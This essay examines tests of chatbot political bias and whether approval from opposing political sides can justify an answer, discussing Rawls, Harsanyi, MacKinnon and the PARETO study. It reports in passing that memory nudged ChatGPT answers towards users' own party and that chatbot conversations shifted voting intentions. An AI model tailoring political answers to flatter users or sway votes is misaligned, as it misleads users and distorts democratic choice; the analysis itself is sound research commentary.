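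Because models vary their answers, the Post also asked each model every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the answers. The classifier agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, so the results weren't a fluke of one run. Repeating the test can't establish whether conservatives and liberals would have classified the answers the same way.

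OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more space to add context. The 30-word limit leaves only about 15 words for each side, but Gemini still presented both almost every time, so the limit didn't force the other models to take a side. People often use these products for quick answers, so it is useful to know which argument a model keeps when it has little room, but the test is poor evidence about longer answers.

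Counting sides also rewards some answers that few people would want. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post's method counts that answer as balanced and a flat "no" as one-sided. If most people on the left and right reject conquest, a flat "no" could easily win more approval from both. The Decoder similarly objects that a right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. This may excuse some of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers, but hardly its endorsement of single-payer healthcare or of abolishing the electoral college, which are disputes about policy and values.

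### Distance from Swedish political parties

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology compared language models with political parties. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and social media posts. They worded each combination in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way. They gave six models a total of 148,302 requests, all in Swedish, and obtained 146,350 usable texts.

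Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every text on a five-step scale, from only support (+2) through neutral or balanced (0) to only opposition (−2), with refusals counted separately. The researchers averaged each model's scores on the neutral requests to get its position on each proposal. They took the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties from popular online voting guides and measured the average gap between each model and each party on 97 proposals. Two people were due to check a sample of 540 classifications, but they hadn't finished when the study appeared.

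All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, which is centre-left, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology announced in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the responses of every chatbot except Grok usually fell in the middle of Swedish politics.

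The distances only weakly support that description. The voting guides give each party a position of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly neutral texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party most often took mild positions. The measured averages, which run from 1.45 to 1.92, could come from a model with moderate centre-left positions or from one that mostly takes no position.

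Averages can also conceal strong positions on particular issues. Grok looked centrist overall, about equally close to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. But on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It was also more conservative than the others on deportation, prison for children and legal gender.

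GPT's texts were mostly neutral or balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts only supported the proposal. This doesn't make Grok left-wing or right-wing, because some proposals came from each side. Grok may have just followed the wording of the requests. For example, the researchers count "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as neutral, but many writers would take it as an instruction to argue in favour.

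A text's position on a party scale also depends on the country, so the same text could be centrist in Sweden and left of centre in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their result with a similar American study in which every model leaned towards the Democrats, and suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics explains part of the difference.

### What the US government requires

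In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets out two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

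The order thus describes neutrality without defining anything an agency could measure. Its rule for developers also depends on intention, but a company could slant a model unintentionally by training it on a politically lopsided group of raters. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued procurement guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts. Agencies are also to obtain documents from suppliers, including a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The guidance sets no standard test or passing score, so a company can cite whichever measure it prefers.

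The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* infers that Anthropic and OpenAI developed their tests in response to the administration's demands. The timing of the two publications is consistent with this, but Anthropic was already reporting on political bias five months before the order.

### Why the results disagree

OpenAI's and xAI's models change places depending on the test.

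| Test | What it measures | Judge | OpenAI's model | xAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5: 89%, fifth of six | Grok 4: 96%, second of six |
| Schaul | Sides present in a 30-word answer | A reporter | GPT-5.5: 80% left only, the most of six | Grok 4.3: 40% left only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Stance taken in Swedish writing tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Chat Latest: mostly neutral on 77 of 107 proposals, the most of six | Grok 4.3: mostly neutral on 9, the fewest |
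| Stray and colleagues (PARETO) | Approval on each side | People on both sides | GPT-5.4: 0.60 conservative, 0.72 liberal | Grok 4.1: 0.60 conservative, 0.61 liberal |

Differences between the versions probably explain some of this spread, but a single unchanged model could also produce one like it. Suppose a model argues for a carbon tax when limited to 30 words, gives a balanced answer when allowed 150, and writes equally good essays for and against the tax on request. The Post's method would record the 30-word answer as left-leaning. Anthropic's would give the pair of essays full marks, and on a party scale the two essays would average zero. People on both sides might give the 150-word answer an approval score of 0.60. All four results would be correct, and a developer could truthfully advertise any of them.

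Measuring perceived fairness also requires asking readers. Stanford GSB reports that in the perceived-slant study, instructing models to be neutral also led people to rate the answers' quality higher. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their party. In PARETO, however, people approved slightly more of answers that argued their own side. The two studies used different questions and ratings, so people's judgments of an answer may depend on what a survey asks about it.

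Most of these tests also leave out the information a chatbot has saved about its user. Researchers at Princeton ran political questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 167 people in five closely contested states, with the memory feature on and off. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) gives preliminary results from the week after the midterms. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer. Memory changed the slant by slightly more than it varied between repeated answers. The shift towards the user's own party was smaller still, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could be due to chance, but the same team had found such a shift before the election. A test without memory may therefore miss a small part of what users experience.

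Only PARETO and the perceived-slant study score answers using ratings from people on opposing sides. The developers' tests, the Post's, the Chalmers study and the Princeton audit all rely on AI judges or a reporter. Anthropic says it wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side "would recognize and support". Testing this seems to require people who hold those views, since they are best placed to judge. Anthropic could keep its mirrored requests and have opponents of the carbon tax grade the essay against it and supporters grade the essay in favour. If each group was about equally satisfied with the case for its own side, that would be better evidence of even-handedness than Claude's grades for both essays.

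## Whether agreement across political divides gives an answer authority

Suppose a developer tests answer C, the balanced account of the carbon tax, and finds that people on both sides approve of it. That is a fact about the raters. It becomes a reason to give C to everyone who asks only with the help of a further claim, and defenders of bridging rules may have any of three in mind:

- Agreement makes the answer right.
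- Agreement is evidence that the answer is right.
- Agreement makes it legitimate to give everyone the answer, whether or not it is right.

### What agreement could show

Few people would say outright that agreement makes an answer right. If it did, C would become wrong as soon as enough raters changed their minds, even if no fact or argument had changed. The philosopher Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people can be mistaken about values, so their existing beliefs and choices can't settle what an AI system ought to do. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and he thinks ours may be making similar errors. Opposing sides can easily share such an error. Agreement can at most make an answer neutral by definition. Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval, which leaves open whether that answer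 is correct.

Treating agreement as evidence is more promising, though a lot depends on who agrees. Suppose an answer makes a factual claim that helps the case for the tax, and the claim is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate. Supporters of the tax approve of 90% of accurate claims of this kind and 80% of inaccurate ones, because both help their side. Opponents approve of 50% of the accurate claims and 20% of the inaccurate ones. A supporter's approval raises the probability that the claim is accurate from 50% to only 53%, while an opponent's raises it to 71%. Approval from both, if they judge independently, raises it to 74%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the opponent, who had a motive to object. Researchers found that displayed Community Notes on COVID-19 vaccines were highly accurate, which is consistent with this effect. But if both people share a misconception and would approve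 of the claim even if it were false, their agreement is not evidence that it is accurate.

C doesn't say whether the country should adopt the tax, so approval of C can't be evidence about that. At most, it is evidence that C states each side's case well, and people are in a good position to judge this for their own side. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed asking people whether a text fairly represents their view among others, rather than whether it is the text they want. The main PARETO results use a simpler question about approval. Replies to all the study's questions were correlated, so raters may not be separating a fair account of their view from an answer they like.

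### Agreement on principles

An argument from legitimacy doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, which the American philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even a developer who had discovered the true morality couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and reasoning alone. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore impose some people's values on others, which Gabriel regards as a step towards domination. He concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical", and that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

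Rawls's answer, which he developed for states, was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they hold life sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights reduce harm. A principle for chatbots might be that on questions of contested values, a model should endorse neither side and should state each side's case in terms its supporters accept. A religious conservative might accept this because he doesn't want a technology company instructing his children, and a liberal might because she agrees with John Stuart Mill that people should hear the strongest case for opposing views.

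Such a consensus concerns a principle, whereas PARETO measured approval of particular answers. A rater may like C because it presents his side's case well, but reject the principle when it requires a paragraph presenting his opponents' case on abortion. To find out whether people accept the principle, researchers would have to ask them about it directly, including on issues where it disadvantages their own side.

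Ratings also don't carry the authority of votes. Gabriel argues that democratic procedures can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, and that this endorsement makes it binding in a way that a good justification alone does not. PARETO's participants judged text for pay and were not asked to authorise anything.

Even open support for a principle may be only a truce. Suppose side L accepts balanced answers only because it fears that the developer would otherwise argue against the tax. Once it gains power, it will demand answer A. Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), called an arrangement based only on self-interest or group interest a "mere modus vivendi". He thought it couldn't be stable because it depends on circumstances that happen to hold. In an overlapping consensus, side L would keep to the principle after gaining power because it accepts the principle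 for moral reasons.

In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, Basu (2021) disputes Rawls's view that self-interested reasoning can't motivate restraint or cooperation. A truce over chatbots might indeed last if each side expects to lose power again eventually. But approval scores would look the same under a truce as under a consensus, so a developer can't use them to determine which one exists.

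Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, treats overlapping consensus as an ideal to strive for, or a standard for judging actual societies. By that standard, agreement about AI is weak. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which found that 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed on what these words meant, and companies had written the largest share of them. Few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. Gabriel thinks it may be premature to speak of a consensus. He wants principles that give concrete guidance and that people still support after seeing them in practice. A promise that a model will be balanced, like a promise that it will be fair, is vague until people have seen how the model answers questions about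 abortion.

### A source both sides can trust

Stray and colleagues also offer a more practical defence. Drawing on research about conflict mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to maintain trust and legitimacy on both sides. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately, because people who share no source of information will find every other dispute harder to resolve. They accept that some AI systems should campaign for a cause, and claim only that a society needs some models that are widely used and broadly trusted.

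Stray also argues that a model needs a sensible default for questions nobody foresaw, because a company can't work out the correct moral position on every question in every country. He cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. It seems obvious that everyone should get the same answer, but much less obvious what that answer should be. Stray would choose the answer of maximum equal approval out of equal respect for the people who disagree, which doesn't require their opinions to be equally good.

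The trust argument is a prediction, so evidence could refute it. In PARETO, people who approved of an answer also tended to say that they trusted the model and would use it in future. This is encouraging but weak support, because they gave these replies in one sitting about one short answer, and a single good impression could have produced them all. The study didn't follow anyone to see whether they would stay with a balanced model when a more agreeable one was available.

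Trust isn't valuable in itself either. If everyone relies on one source and it is wrong about how far a carbon tax cuts emissions, everyone makes the same mistake, and there may be no other respected source to expose it. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that mediators with close ties to a conflict sometimes succeed. People may therefore be able to trust a model that openly takes a side instead of staying neutral.

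### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls asked what principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their own beliefs and place in society so that nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. Stray and colleagues argue that maximum equal approval passes this test because it treats the sides symmetrically. They add that it maximises the lowest approval, in keeping with Rawls's concern for the worst off.

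The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to reach a different conclusion, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. He assumed that a person behind the veil is equally likely to turn out to be anyone and doesn't mind risk, and so will choose whatever offers the highest average. In the carbon tax example, this person has a 60% chance of landing on side L, so their expected approval is 0.62 from answer A and 0.60 from answer C. They choose A, as pooling does. Under Rawls's reasoning, they would choose C, because they would judge each answer by the worst position they could end up in.

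Averaging gives every person the same weight, while comparing the sides' scores gives every side the same weight. Both are symmetrical, so symmetry is no reason to prefer either. When the sides' scores are compared, each of the 40 raters on side R has one and a half times as much influence on his side's score as a rater on side L has on his. Someone behind the veil of ignorance will turn out to be a person rather than a side, and could reasonably ask why his influence should depend on how many people agree with him.

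Attitude to risk matters more. A's advantage is only 0.02 and comes with a 40% chance of an approval score of 0.20. The formula that Bakker and colleagues used to penalise inequality can also describe a dislike of risk, and a mild dislike (an $\alpha$ above about 0.17) is enough to favour C. Harsanyi could object that a proper measure of utility already includes attitudes to risk, but a response on a five-point survey scale isn't a utility in that sense.

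Rawls's caution also needs a defence, because it makes most sense when the worst outcome would be intolerable, and reading a disagreeable answer about taxes is tolerable. Rawls was also concerned with the people whose lives go worst overall, but the side that likes an answer least may be rich and powerful.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that AI researchers cite in favour of adding up preferences. Suppose that every individual's choices, and those made on the group's behalf, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose also that the group's choices respect any preference that everybody shares. The group's utility from an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

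$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \cdots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't set the weights, and Harsanyi used the veil of ignorance to argue that they should be equal. The theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Two sides that disagree about how much a carbon tax would cut emissions don't meet that condition.

A person behind the veil of ignorance might prefer a different kind of rule. He doesn't know which of his beliefs will be false, so he might want a source that will correct him, even if he would rate it lower for doing so.

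### Ratings and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference-based training because what people approve of can differ from what they have reason to want. They argue that a preference is only an ordering of options and doesn't record the values and reasons from which people constructed it. Two raters might give C the same score, one because it explains how the tax would affect farmers and the other because it is short. They would want quite different answers about nuclear power, but a reward model that learns only from their scores can't predict this.

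People's values may also not fit on a single scale. A rater who cares about both clarity and completeness may have no settled view of how to trade one against the other, but still has to give a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can usually make such trade-offs in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, but that this gets harder as a system does a wider range of things.

Preferences change too, sometimes because of the system itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so satisfying their preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their choices or has shaped what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends to pluralist methods Bakker and colleagues' criticism that alignment work treats preferences as uniform and fixed. Bridging rules partly address the problem of uniformity by separating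 the sides, but they still average preferences within each side and don't account for changes in preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give cases in which counting preferences doesn't show what a model should do. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but they don't settle whether the model should generate the stories, and copyright holders may deserve a veto. In another case, most raters may be insensitive to antisemitic tropes, so a model trained on their judgments of harm produces them. Giving more weight to the people harmed by such material would help, but a bridging rule wouldn't if raters on both sides of the carbon tax were equally insensitive.

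Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. They still accept ratings as proxies for values, as long as nobody mistakes them for the goal. A rater who judges whether an answer is helpful or harmless is applying a standard, so his judgment is evidence of what the standard requires. Side R's ratings can likewise be evidence of whether C states its case fairly. This is a good defense of testing with approval scores, but a weaker defense of training a model to raise those scores as far as possible, since that turns the proxy into the goal.

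Defenders of approval can also point out that negotiated standards need something like approval too, because someone has to find out whether people accept them. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each party run its own system if the effects on others are small. The first option requires guessing what people would accept, and the natural way to check the guess is to ask them. Separate systems may affect others more than they seem to, because if a chatbot influences its users' votes, its slant affects everyone else too. Stray cites an early 2024 experiment in which Potter and colleagues found that talking with several models made people more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points.

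### When one side rejects an established fact

Stray and colleagues concede that approval is "not synonymous with truth", and they restricted PARETO to questions that turn on values. Users won't observe that restriction. Suppose someone asks whether human activity is warming the planet, and the sides consist of people who accept this finding and people who reject it. A model has four candidate answers, with these invented approval scores:

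| Answer | Accept the finding | Reject the finding | Difference | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the finding bluntly | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| States it and addresses common doubts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Calls the science unsettled | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Denies the finding | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

All four answers are on the Pareto frontier. Maximum equal approval and maximin both select the answer that falsely calls the science unsettled. The product rule selects the accurate answer that addresses doubts, but only because of these particular scores. If people who accept the finding gave the "unsettled" answer 0.55, its product would be 0.33 and the product rule would select it too.

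Stray and colleagues reply that few real controversies are purely factual. They argue that people differ about which sources and methods are credible, and that many apparent disputes about facts are about how to interpret them. This is true of much of the argument over a carbon tax, where estimates of the likely cut in emissions depend on contestable economic models. The reply is less convincing when the dispute is about whether the planet is warming. One side of a dispute about which sources to trust can be wrong, and an answer that presents the dispute as a difference in values misdescribes it.

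They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should move the answer of maximum equal approval away from the side that relies on them. In the example, suppose the "unsettled" answer annoys people who accept the finding enough that they lower its score from 0.45 to 0.30. Maximin now selects the accurate answer that addresses doubts. The difference measure, which Stray and colleagues used, still selects the false answer, because its scores of 0.30 and 0.60 are closer together than the accurate answer's 0.80 and 0.40. It selects the accurate answer only when the false answer's lower score falls below 0.20.

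People who reject the finding can also penalise answers they consider misleading, and they believe the accurate answer is misleading. If they cut its score from 0.40 to 0.20, maximin again selects the "unsettled" answer. The process favours truth only if people punish falsehoods more reliably than unwelcome truths. Stray and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as an empirical question for future work. They cite research suggesting that partisan motives help crowdsourced fact-checking, which offers some support, but a fact-checking programme can leave a post without a note when the sides disagree, while a chatbot has to answer or refuse.

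A developer could avoid relying on it by excluding inaccurate answers first and applying a bridging rule to the rest. With only the two accurate answers left in the table, every rule selects the one that addresses doubts. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a similar requirement, that AI be accurate even when people would rather be flattered, and defends it as what people want on reflection. Excluding inaccurate answers first makes the bridging rule somewhat less appealing, because someone must decide which facts are settled, and approval from both sides no longer justifies the whole answer. That seems acceptable for the warming question but would be harder to justify for a disputed estimate of what a carbon tax would do.

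### Equal space for unequal cases

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Giving each side of a dispute about values its own paragraph isn't false balance, because it implies nothing about the evidence. But if a settled fact gets one paragraph for and one against, readers who take the layout as a guide to expert opinion will be misled.

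Stray thinks a model should give most users a plain answer about the Earth's shape, since hedging every mention of it would be tiresome. But if the user believes the Earth is flat, he thinks the answer should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the better arguments on the other side will prevail. He would consider showing flat-Earth arguments to everyone if an important policy debate ever depended on them. His test for including a position is how many people hold it, or perhaps how many it affects.

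Stray and colleagues make the test more precise with a clustering method. If an answer has room for $k$ positions and the population has $n$ people, any sufficiently like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people is entitled to representation, whatever the merits of its ideas. Among 100 people, a group of 20 that rejects global warming would qualify if the answer covered five positions but not if it covered four. Stray and colleagues think it is usually wise to represent even dangerous ideas, because factions that a democracy excludes may attack it, but they make an exception for incitement to imminent violence. The criterion is a good way to decide who deserves a hearing, but it doesn't measure how much confidence a reader should have in the positions it includes.

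The hostile media effect may explain why some PARETO participants called balanced answers one-sided. Because of this effect, a stronger argument for one side is likely to make the other side find a model's answer less fair, even when no facts are in dispute. Stray expects that the best achievable answer to a question such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. A low score can therefore reflect a bitter dispute rather than a bad answer.

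If one side is more suspicious of AI than the other, requiring equal approval also changes what the answer says. Suppose answer C scores 0.60 with both sides, and a version that concedes more to side R scores 0.55 with side L and 0.65 with side R. C is the maximum equal approval answer. Now suppose side R comes to distrust AI and rates everything 0.10 lower. C's scores become 0.60 and 0.50, and the other version's become 0.55 and 0.55. The rule now selects the version that favours side R, even though neither text has changed and nobody has lied about their opinion.

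This switch is correct under the trust argument, because the distrustful side is the one the model risks losing. But it is a mistake if approval is supposed to be evidence of fairness, because side R's general distrust has no bearing on whether C states its case well. A developer who treats approval as evidence of fairness could subtract each rater's usual leniency, as Community Notes does, but would then publish answers that one side visibly likes less.

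Stray and colleagues want the strongest fair arguments from each side, and reject deliberately weakening one side's case to please a suspicious opposing side. They expect people to mark down an answer that argues their own side's case badly. This should limit the problem, at least among raters who know their side's best arguments well enough to notice when they are missing.

### Changing people's minds

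If developers defined a neutral model as one that never changes anyone's political views, training for neutrality would penalise good reasons for changing one's mind as heavily as bad ones. Stray describes how a developer could train such a model by measuring people's voting intentions before and after they talk to it and adjusting it until the average shift is zero. Suppose that good evidence about the carbon tax would lead ten in every hundred undecided people to support it. To bring the shift down to zero, the model would have to withhold some of that evidence or give opposing arguments more weight than they deserve. AI safety researchers know the same problem from robotics, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings will also obstruct changes made by other people.

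The shift towards Biden in Potter and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't on its own prove that the models were biased, because people may have responded to sound arguments rather than to a selective account. Maximum equal approval can help to separate the two. Answers are allowed to persuade people, but both sides rate whether the presentation was fair. If an answer wins over many opponents of the carbon tax and those who remain opposed still call it fair, manipulation is a less likely explanation. If they call it unfair, we can't tell from their ratings whether the answer misled people or included a good argument they would rather nobody had heard.

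## Whose values a centrist aggregate represents

Critics of combining opposed preferences into one target call the result a centrist aggregate and argue that it reflects the values of the particular people whose ratings went into it. People use "centrist" to mean a compromise policy, the opinion of the median rater, or an answer that both sides accept as fair. The criticism is much more damaging to some of these than to others.

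### Three centres on one issue

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters how late in pregnancy abortion should be legal on request. The 60 on side L say up to week 24, and the 40 on side R say up to week 6.

- A compromise policy splits the difference between the two positions. It sets the limit at week 15, which no rater proposed.
- The median opinion is the one in the middle when the raters line up in order of their answers. It is week 24, which is simply side L's position.
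- An answer that both sides accept as fair recommends no limit. It explains why side L gives priority to a woman's control over her body and why side R gives priority to the life of the fetus.

Either side can shift the compromise by demanding more, but the smaller side can shift the median only by gaining enough people to outnumber the larger one. If side R's 40 raters demanded a complete ban (week 0), the compromise would fall from week 15 to week 12, but the median would stay at week 24. If the developer had instead recruited 40 people from side L and 60 from side R, with both sides' positions unchanged, the median would be week 6, but the compromise would still be week 15.

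A fair account of the dispute should change only when the sides' reasons change, but a high approval score doesn't guarantee that an answer is fair in this sense. A text that recommends an abortion limit at week 15 could get lukewarm approval from both sides and still beat a clumsy summary of their arguments, so a bridging rule would select the compromise policy. PARETO's balanced answers described both sides' cases because they followed a template, and on abortion, conservatives still approved of them much less than of answers that took the conservative side.

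### A centre that moves with the pool

The centre of political opinion depends on when, where and among whom it is measured. Irish voters gave the unborn a constitutional right to life in 1983 and repealed it in 2018, each time by about two to one. A model that always gave the median Irish opinion would have changed sides on abortion between the two votes. A text from the middle of Swedish politics can be left of centre in the United States. The platform also matters, because people who take surveys on Prolific differ from the volunteers who rate Community Notes, and neither group is a random sample of voters.

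In a position paper, Gârbacea argues that existing preference data mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. The paper cites a 2023 study in which models' opinions correlated more strongly with those of liberal, educated and Western groups than with those of other groups, with correlation coefficients differing by up to 0.3. Those models are now several generations old, but a few thousand people still supply the ratings for a product that may have hundreds of millions of users.

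Defenders of bridging rules can accept most of this. Stray and colleagues define neutrality relative to a population and intend others to repeat the measurement in other countries. An answer can be fair to the people arguing about abortion in Ireland today without being fair to everyone who has ever argued about it, and an Irish reader mainly needs it to be fair to the people arguing now. The objection refutes the claim that the median opinion is neutral. It is weaker against an answer that both sides accept, because the size of each side doesn't affect that answer's score. However, a pool with unusually strict or relaxed members on one side can still change the result.

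A developer with users in many countries still has to decide which pool of raters to use for which users. Separate pools for each country would work for domestic disputes. In a dispute between countries, such as the one over Nagorno-Karabakh, they could give Armenians and Azerbaijanis contradictory answers. A joint pool that treats each country as one side would avoid this, but someone has to recognize that the dispute needs one. Drawing raters by lottery, as Sana and colleagues did, can make them resemble a chosen population, but someone still has to choose that population.

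### Counting sides and counting people

Rules that compare the sides' scores give each member of the smaller side more influence than each member of the larger one. In an 80 to 20 split, a member of the smaller side counts four times as much. In a 99 to 1 split, the one person on the smaller side would count 99 times as much, and the answer could change with that person's mood.

A developer could respond by making approval proportional to the size of each side, a variant that Stray and colleagues allow for, but this overcorrects. In an 80 to 20 split, the target would be four times as much approval from side L as from side R. Of the carbon tax answers, A comes closest, because its scores of 0.90 and 0.20 have a ratio of 4.5. The developer would then select A, which argues side L's case, over the balanced answer, as pooling would.

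A better defence is that a chatbot's answer resembles a hearing more than a vote. A court hears both parties, even if one is a single tenant and the other is a company with thousands of shareholders, and the judge can then find for either. An answer that states each side's case likewise leaves the reader free to agree with the majority. This defence doesn't cover a compromise policy, because recommending week 15 is a decision, and 20 people would have as much influence over it as the other 80. The median opinion avoids the objection because it counts everyone once, but it may include nothing the smaller side wants.

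A developer who compares the preferences of political sides also needs to set a minimum size for a side, because equal weight seems reasonable for a side with 20% of the population but absurd for one with 0.1%.

### Whether equal treatment preserves existing power

Two sides can also differ in power. In *Weaponizing the First Amendment* (2020), the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argues that treating unequal parties identically tends to keep them unequal. She writes about the constitutional protection of free speech in the United States. Early in the twentieth century, dissenting judges wanted to protect radicals and pacifists partly because these speakers were weak and the state was strong. From the 1970s, courts instead developed a doctrine of neutrality, under which the law must not favour one message over another. MacKinnon traces this to formal equality, the principle of treating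 like cases alike regardless of who dominates whom. She calls the doctrine "an instrument of reproduction of the status quo". Her main examples are rulings that protected a Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, and struck down a law that treated pornography as sex discrimination.

*Imagining an Antisubordinating First Amendment*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, similarly finds that the winners in free speech cases used to be marginalised people and are now much more likely to be corporations and other powerful actors. It also attributes this change to a formal idea of equality, and rejects the explanation that free speech law has simply become too broad.

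Maximum equal approval is a kind of formal equality, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge, and they give three replies to MacKinnon.

Their first reply is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that the rule gives each member of the smaller side more weight. This works only when the smaller side is also the less powerful one. Women aren't a minority, yet sex inequality is central to MacKinnon's argument. In a dispute over taxing the wealthy, one of PARETO's 20 issues, the smaller side could easily be the richer one, and the rule would then strengthen people who already have influence. The sides are also defined by opinion, so members of a disadvantaged group may be on both.

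They also argue that openly favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive people away from a source that everyone could otherwise share. This may be true, but it shows only that unequal treatment has a drawback, not that equal treatment is fair. Someone who considers the existing arrangement unjust might accept that drawback.

Finally, people often disagree about which side has more power. This is the most persuasive reply, because a developer who wanted to favour the weaker side on abortion would first have to identify it. The answer might differ between a state that bans abortion and one that permits it, and each side could point to courts, legislatures or newspapers it considers hostile. But the question can have an answer even when people disagree about it, and in some cases few people would disagree, such as a conflict between a government and the journalists it has imprisoned.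 Stray and colleagues accept that there may be situations in which one side's approval should count for more, and leave the matter to future work.

MacKinnon's argument is also somewhat weaker when applied to chatbots instead of courts. A court that strikes down a law removes a protection that a weaker group had won, whereas a balanced answer removes nothing and may present the best case for change to people who would never have looked for it. The argument applies more strongly to a compromise policy, because a side with enough power to make extreme demands can shift the midpoint towards itself.

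### Positions that two sides leave out

PARETO divided people on abortion into those who wanted it legal in all or most cases and those who wanted it illegal in all or most cases. The Pew Research Center's version of the question separates "all" from "most", which gives four answers. PARETO therefore groups someone who would allow abortion only after rape with someone who would never allow it, although they would probably want different things from a paragraph about their position.

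The wording of the question also affects who is on which side. Stray and colleagues found three common survey questions about gun control. The first asked whether people favoured stricter laws, the second whether it was more important to protect gun rights or control gun violence, and the third whether it was more important to protect the right to own guns or control gun ownership. They based their own question on the third, which had appeared in 39 surveys, because it offered the most distinct positions. A hunter who supports background checks but cares most about his right to own a rifle might be on the control side under the first wording and on the rights side under the third.

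A side's average can also hide the views of a minority within it. Suppose side R has 40 raters, of whom 25 would allow exceptions to an abortion ban and 15 would not. One answer averages 0.64 among the 25 and 0.40 among the 15. A second answer, which presents exceptions as part of side R's case, averages 0.70 and 0.30. Side R's overall average is 0.55 for both, so a rule that uses only each side's average doesn't account for the 15 raters' lower scores for the second answer.

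The clustering method that Stray and colleagues suggest finds the positions from people's opinions instead of assuming two sides. It comes from Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Proportionally Representative Clustering*. The method treats each person as a point and uses a distance, $d$, to measure how far apart two opinions are. Suppose there are $n$ people, and an answer has room for a set $X$ of $k$ positions. Take any group $S$ with at least $\ell n/k$ members, where $\ell$ is a whole number, and let $y$ be the largest distance between two of its members. The chosen positions are proportionally representative if every such group satisfies

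$$\big|\{c \in X : d(i,c) \le y \text{ for some } i \in S\}\big| \ge \ell$$

With 1,000 people and room for four positions, a group of 250 gets one place and a group of 500 gets two. The distance $y$ makes the promise stricter the more closely a group's members agree. If all 250 hold exactly the same opinion, $y$ is zero and the answer must include that opinion. If their opinions are scattered, one position roughly near them is enough.

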